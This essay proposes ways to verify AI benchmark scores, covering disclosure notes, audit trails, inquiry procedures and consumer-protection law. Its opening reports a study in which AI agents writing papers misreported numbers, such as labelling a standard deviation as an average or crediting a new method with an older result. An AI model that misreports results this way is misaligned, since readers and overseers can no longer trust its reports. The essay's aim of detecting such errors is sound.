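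Some agents reported a standard deviation as an average or credited a new method with the older method's result. The only match for one reported multiplier, 1.57, was a log line showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Searching the files for a number does little to catch such errors, and in this study it would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The hypothetical lab's best run scored 71.4%, and its average without ten broken tasks is also 71.4%. If an engineer printed the best run's score under the label "average without broken tasks", a search would also miss the error.

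Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then checks whether slightly different, made-up numbers would match just as well. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 were correctly sourced. But most of the numbers it did not approve were correctly sourced too, so a failed check is a reason to look further, not evidence of misconduct.

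The papers covered fields such as plasma physics. Launch tables have fewer numbers and probably more people checking them, but similar mistakes still occur. Anthropic, for example, put the wrong model's name on several figures. A lab can prevent many of these mistakes by having a script fill in the table directly from the runs named in the source list.

### A model disclosure note

The launch table should report "70.0%, average of 5 runs, all 500 tasks". The technical documentation could include a note like this fictional example.

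| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example 1, public version, usual safeguards; no other model answered any request |
| Test | Version 2 of the benchmark, all 500 tasks, 2–6 November 2026 |
| Harness | Example Harness 1.4, one attempt per task in each run, 60-minute limit; tuned on 80 other tasks |
| Candidates | No other version or harness tried on these 500 tasks |
| Runs | Five planned, five reported: 68.4%, 70.6%, 69.2%, 71.4%, 70.4% |
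| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 66.4% to 73.6%, covering the choice of tasks and chance between runs |
| Reruns | Ten attempts in the first run, after a server failure; a search of all the logs found no others |
| Exclusions | None. Ten tasks reject every correct repair, a fault discovered after scoring; average without them, 71.4% |
| Grading | The benchmark's own tests; no marks changed |
| Contamination | No copies of the tasks found in the training data; the search could miss reworded ones |
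| Rival | 67.0%, from its developer's website, in a different harness; the gap could be due to chance |
| Records | Plan dated 30 October; full record kept for five years and open to outside reviewers in confidence |

Several entries record that nothing happened. They are still worth including because someone could later disprove a specific statement such as "no marks changed", whereas if the entry were left out, readers couldn't tell whether any marks had changed.

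The note also makes the result look less impressive than the launch table does, especially in the row about the rival. If the launch post claims that the new model is better than the rival, the warning about chance should also appear beside that claim.

### An audit trail for the benchmark

Readers also need to know whether the 500 tasks were good. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would cover how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, what its maintainers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also give a score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

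According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published the findings of its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro but not its verdict on each task. An outsider who has a model's results therefore can't exclude the tasks that OpenAI judged faulty and recalculate the score.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It disclosed nothing about what was in the test or who had checked it, and gave no results for other companies' models.

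The proposal would help readers judge a test, but it covers only part of what can go wrong. A lab could take a benchmark with a perfect audit trail, try six harnesses and publish only the best score. The second score could also mislead if reviewers found the faulty tasks by examining only one model's failures. A public score therefore needs both an audit trail from the benchmark's maintainer and a record from the lab. With an internal benchmark, the lab supplies both, so it should let an outside reviewer inspect a sample of the tasks so that readers don't have to rely solely on the lab's opinion of its own progress.

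### Signs that justify an inquiry

Outsiders usually have to start from the published table. Some oddities in it justify asking for the record, but all of them can have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An odd denominator, such as 477 tasks out of 500 | The other tasks would not run on the lab's computers | Exclusion log |
| A percentage that no whole number of tasks could produce | The score is an average of several runs, or gives partial credit | Run log |
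| Five runs for one model and one for another | The second model was too expensive to run again | Plan |
| A much lower score in an independent rerun | The outsider used another harness, time limit or model variant | Version list |
| The same unusual score in two cells | Coincidence, or a copying mistake | Source list |

The second sign is a score that a single run on the stated number of tasks could not produce. A run on 500 tasks can produce only multiples of 0.2%, so a score of 71.3% would mean that the model had solved 356.5 tasks. The lab may have dropped a task without saying so, since 356 out of 499 is 71.3%. It may also have averaged two runs in which the model solved 356 and 357 tasks. With five runs, the possible scores are only 0.04 points apart, so this check can't rule out any percentage reported to one decimal place.

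Psychologists use a similar check, the GRIM test, to find averages that are impossible for the stated number of participants. Another tool, statcheck, recalculates published statistics, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers it examined. Fraud is unlikely to explain so many inconsistencies, which is a good reason to begin with a question rather than an accusation.

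For a failed rerun, the outsider first has to know how large a difference chance could produce. It would be a mistake to use the interval in the model note, 66.4% to 73.6%, because most of its width comes from the choice of tasks, and both tests used the same ones. Using the earlier assumptions about the invented lab, the standard error from repeating the test is 0.45 points for its five-run average and 1.0 for an outsider's single run. The standard error of the difference is:

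√(0.45² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.1 points

A gap of more than about 2.1 points would therefore be surprising if only chance were involved. If the outsider got 66%, chance would be a poor explanation, even though 66% is just outside the published interval. A different harness could easily explain the gap.

### How editors handle a suspect figure

Journals have a procedure for investigating a suspicious image and reaching a verdict. The Council of Science Editors advises editors to first reassure the authors that the inquiry is confidential and concerns only how they presented the data. The editor can add that moving an image from one program to another often causes inconsistencies like the ones found, so perhaps nobody altered it.

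If the fault is obvious to fix, such as a missing line between two lanes of a gel, the editor asks for a corrected figure and doesn't need the original data. If there is any possibility of fraud, the editor obtains the original data and compares it with the figure. If the data support the paper's interpretation, the authors remake the figure; otherwise, the journal revokes its acceptance.

At the *Journal of Cell Biology*, the managing editor and three academic editors, including the editor-in-chief, must all agree before that happens. They do not investigate intent, according to *The Biologist*. The journal doesn't report the authors to their institution if the lead scientist takes responsibility and acts to prevent a repeat.

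A similar procedure for a disputed AI score could have six steps.

1. If the table only lacks a label, such as the number of runs, the reviewer asks the lab to add it.
2. Otherwise, the reviewer writes to the lab in confidence, names the number and the suspicious sign, mentions the likely innocent explanations and asks for the record.
3. The reviewer follows the lab's description from the raw record to the published number, then recalculates the number without the disputed step.
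4. If readers would still draw the same conclusion, the lab corrects the table or the note and states what it changed.
5. If they would not, the lab withdraws the score everywhere it published it. Four people, none of whom works for the lab or a competitor, must first agree that the conclusion fails.
6. If the lab can't or won't produce the record, the reviewer lists the score as "unverified" and makes no accusation of fraud.

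Suppose a lab reports a score of 70.0%, an outsider gets 66%, and the difference leads to an inquiry. The record shows that the lab gave the model 60 minutes per task, while the outsider allowed 30. The lab's score is genuine, but a customer with a shorter limit would get worse results. The lab should therefore print the time limit beside the score, and the inquiry can conclude this without deciding whether the lab meant to hide anything.

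The reviewer could use an AI model to search the record but shouldn't let it decide the case. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge regrade 30 of the agents' papers, it passed 12 for integrity, while the first judge had passed six.

The procedure needs two changes because a launch score is already public, whereas a journal editor can usually settle a problem quietly before publication. Confidentiality should have a time limit, perhaps two weeks, because customers may be relying on the score during the inquiry. The lab should also announce any correction publicly, because a quiet change to the launch table would leave earlier readers with the wrong number.

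### Who could act as the editor

A company can publish a launch table on its own website without an editor's approval. The best substitute for an editor is usually the benchmark's maintainer, who knows the tasks, may have records of submissions and can remove a score from the leaderboard. ImageNet's organisers filled this role in the Baidu case.

Maintainers can't make a company change its own website, and they may depend on the companies whose results they judge for money or access to models. Some also work for a competitor, such as OpenAI in the case of SWE-bench Verified. An independent testing organisation could take over in those cases, provided it discloses who pays for its work. For a safety test, the reviewer might be a government institute, which is better placed to handle dangerous details.

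None of them can force a lab to hand over its records. Their main sanction is the label "unverified", which will matter only if customers and journalists pay attention. A government enforcing a law has stronger powers.

### Where the law draws a line

In the United States, a company that advertises a false accuracy figure can already break consumer-protection law. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was more than 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the company had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing. In testing, the model correctly classified other AI-written text only about 53% of the time. Even if it reached 98% on academic text, the claim would have misled the marketers who used the tool.

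The Federal Trade Commission voted 3-0 to approve a final order against Workado. The company may not claim that a detection product works unless it has reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. The proposed order also required it to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. These duties resemble those in the model note, but they bind only Workado, and no court ruled on the allegations because the company settled.

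The final order is dated 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the Commission has since begun to review its old orders under a White House plan to remove burdens on AI, and has set aside one against Rytr, which sold AI writing tools. It does not appear to have set aside the order against Workado. The Federal Trade Commission (2026) also proposed a policy statement on deceptive AI, but it is about companies that secretly steer a model's answers for ideological reasons, not about test scores.

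State officials can bring similar cases. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, but the state's investigation found that its accuracy figures were probably wrong. Pieces denied breaking the law or misrepresenting the rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, and the settlement included no fine.

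If Pieces counted errors per summary, it would have needed to check about 300,000 independent summaries without finding a severe error to support a rate that low with 95% confidence. The settlement requires clear and conspicuous disclosures about such figures (Holland & Knight, 2024) and ends automatically after five years (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI*).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, prohibits developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about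 whether they follow their own safety rules, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The ban would not cover the hypothetical lab's coding score. It could cover a claim that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, if the developer knew that its test was too weak to show this. But the law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A careful but mistaken safety claim can therefore be legal and still deceptive in the sense used here.

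The New York State Senate's published text of the RAISE Act contains the same ban and exemption. *Section 1427 Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Three objections

A score of 70.0% in a launch post is a factual claim, and businesses rely on such claims. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Some people will object that launch posts are advertising, which customers know not to take literally. This is fair for a phrase like "our smartest model yet", which nobody can test, but not for a score.

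Advertisers also can't leave out whatever they like. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 350-A* requires a New York court deciding whether an advertisement is misleading to consider whether it fails to reveal important facts. A launch post can still be short and lively if it puts the few words readers need beside each number and the rest in the documentation.

Publishing full records would expose secrets and test answers, but a lab can keep a complete record and show it only to a reviewer who has agreed to confidentiality. California's law suggests a way to handle published safety documents. A developer may remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

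A lab can also prove that it hasn't altered a secret record. It runs the record through a program that produces a short code, called a hash, and publishes the hash on launch day. If anyone later changes even one letter of the record, the program will produce a different hash. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a testing system in which test writers would publish hashes of the questions and answers in advance, then reveal a random selection for others to check. In each round they would also retire some questions, and could then release them for research.

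If a question has only four possible answers, anyone can work out a hashed answer by hashing all four and seeing which one matches, so the author has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. A hash also can't show that the record was complete. A lab could delete its bad runs and then publish a hash of the rest. Running the test on the maintainer's server would make this much harder, because the server would count the runs.

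The most serious objection to strict rules is that they punish those who disclose. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* argued that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Strict rules on scores could likewise discourage companies from explaining how they got them. Outsiders know that Claude Fable 5's Terminal-Bench score came from two models because Anthropic reported how often the switch happened. A company that reported only the score would have given its critics much less information.

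California's law deals with part of this problem by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, so they can't simply stay silent. Legislators also softened the ban before passing it. The amendments listed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee include the good-faith exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

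Ordinary benchmark scores have no such protection, so reviewers and journalists would have to provide it. When a lab reports its own error, they could treat the report as a correction, and reserve formal inquiries for errors that outsiders find. They should also be at least as sceptical of a score with no note as of one with a note listing ten faulty tasks, since the score without a note may have the same faults. Leaderboards can help by ranking only scores with complete notes and listing the others separately, so that a lab that discloses nothing is left out of the ranking.
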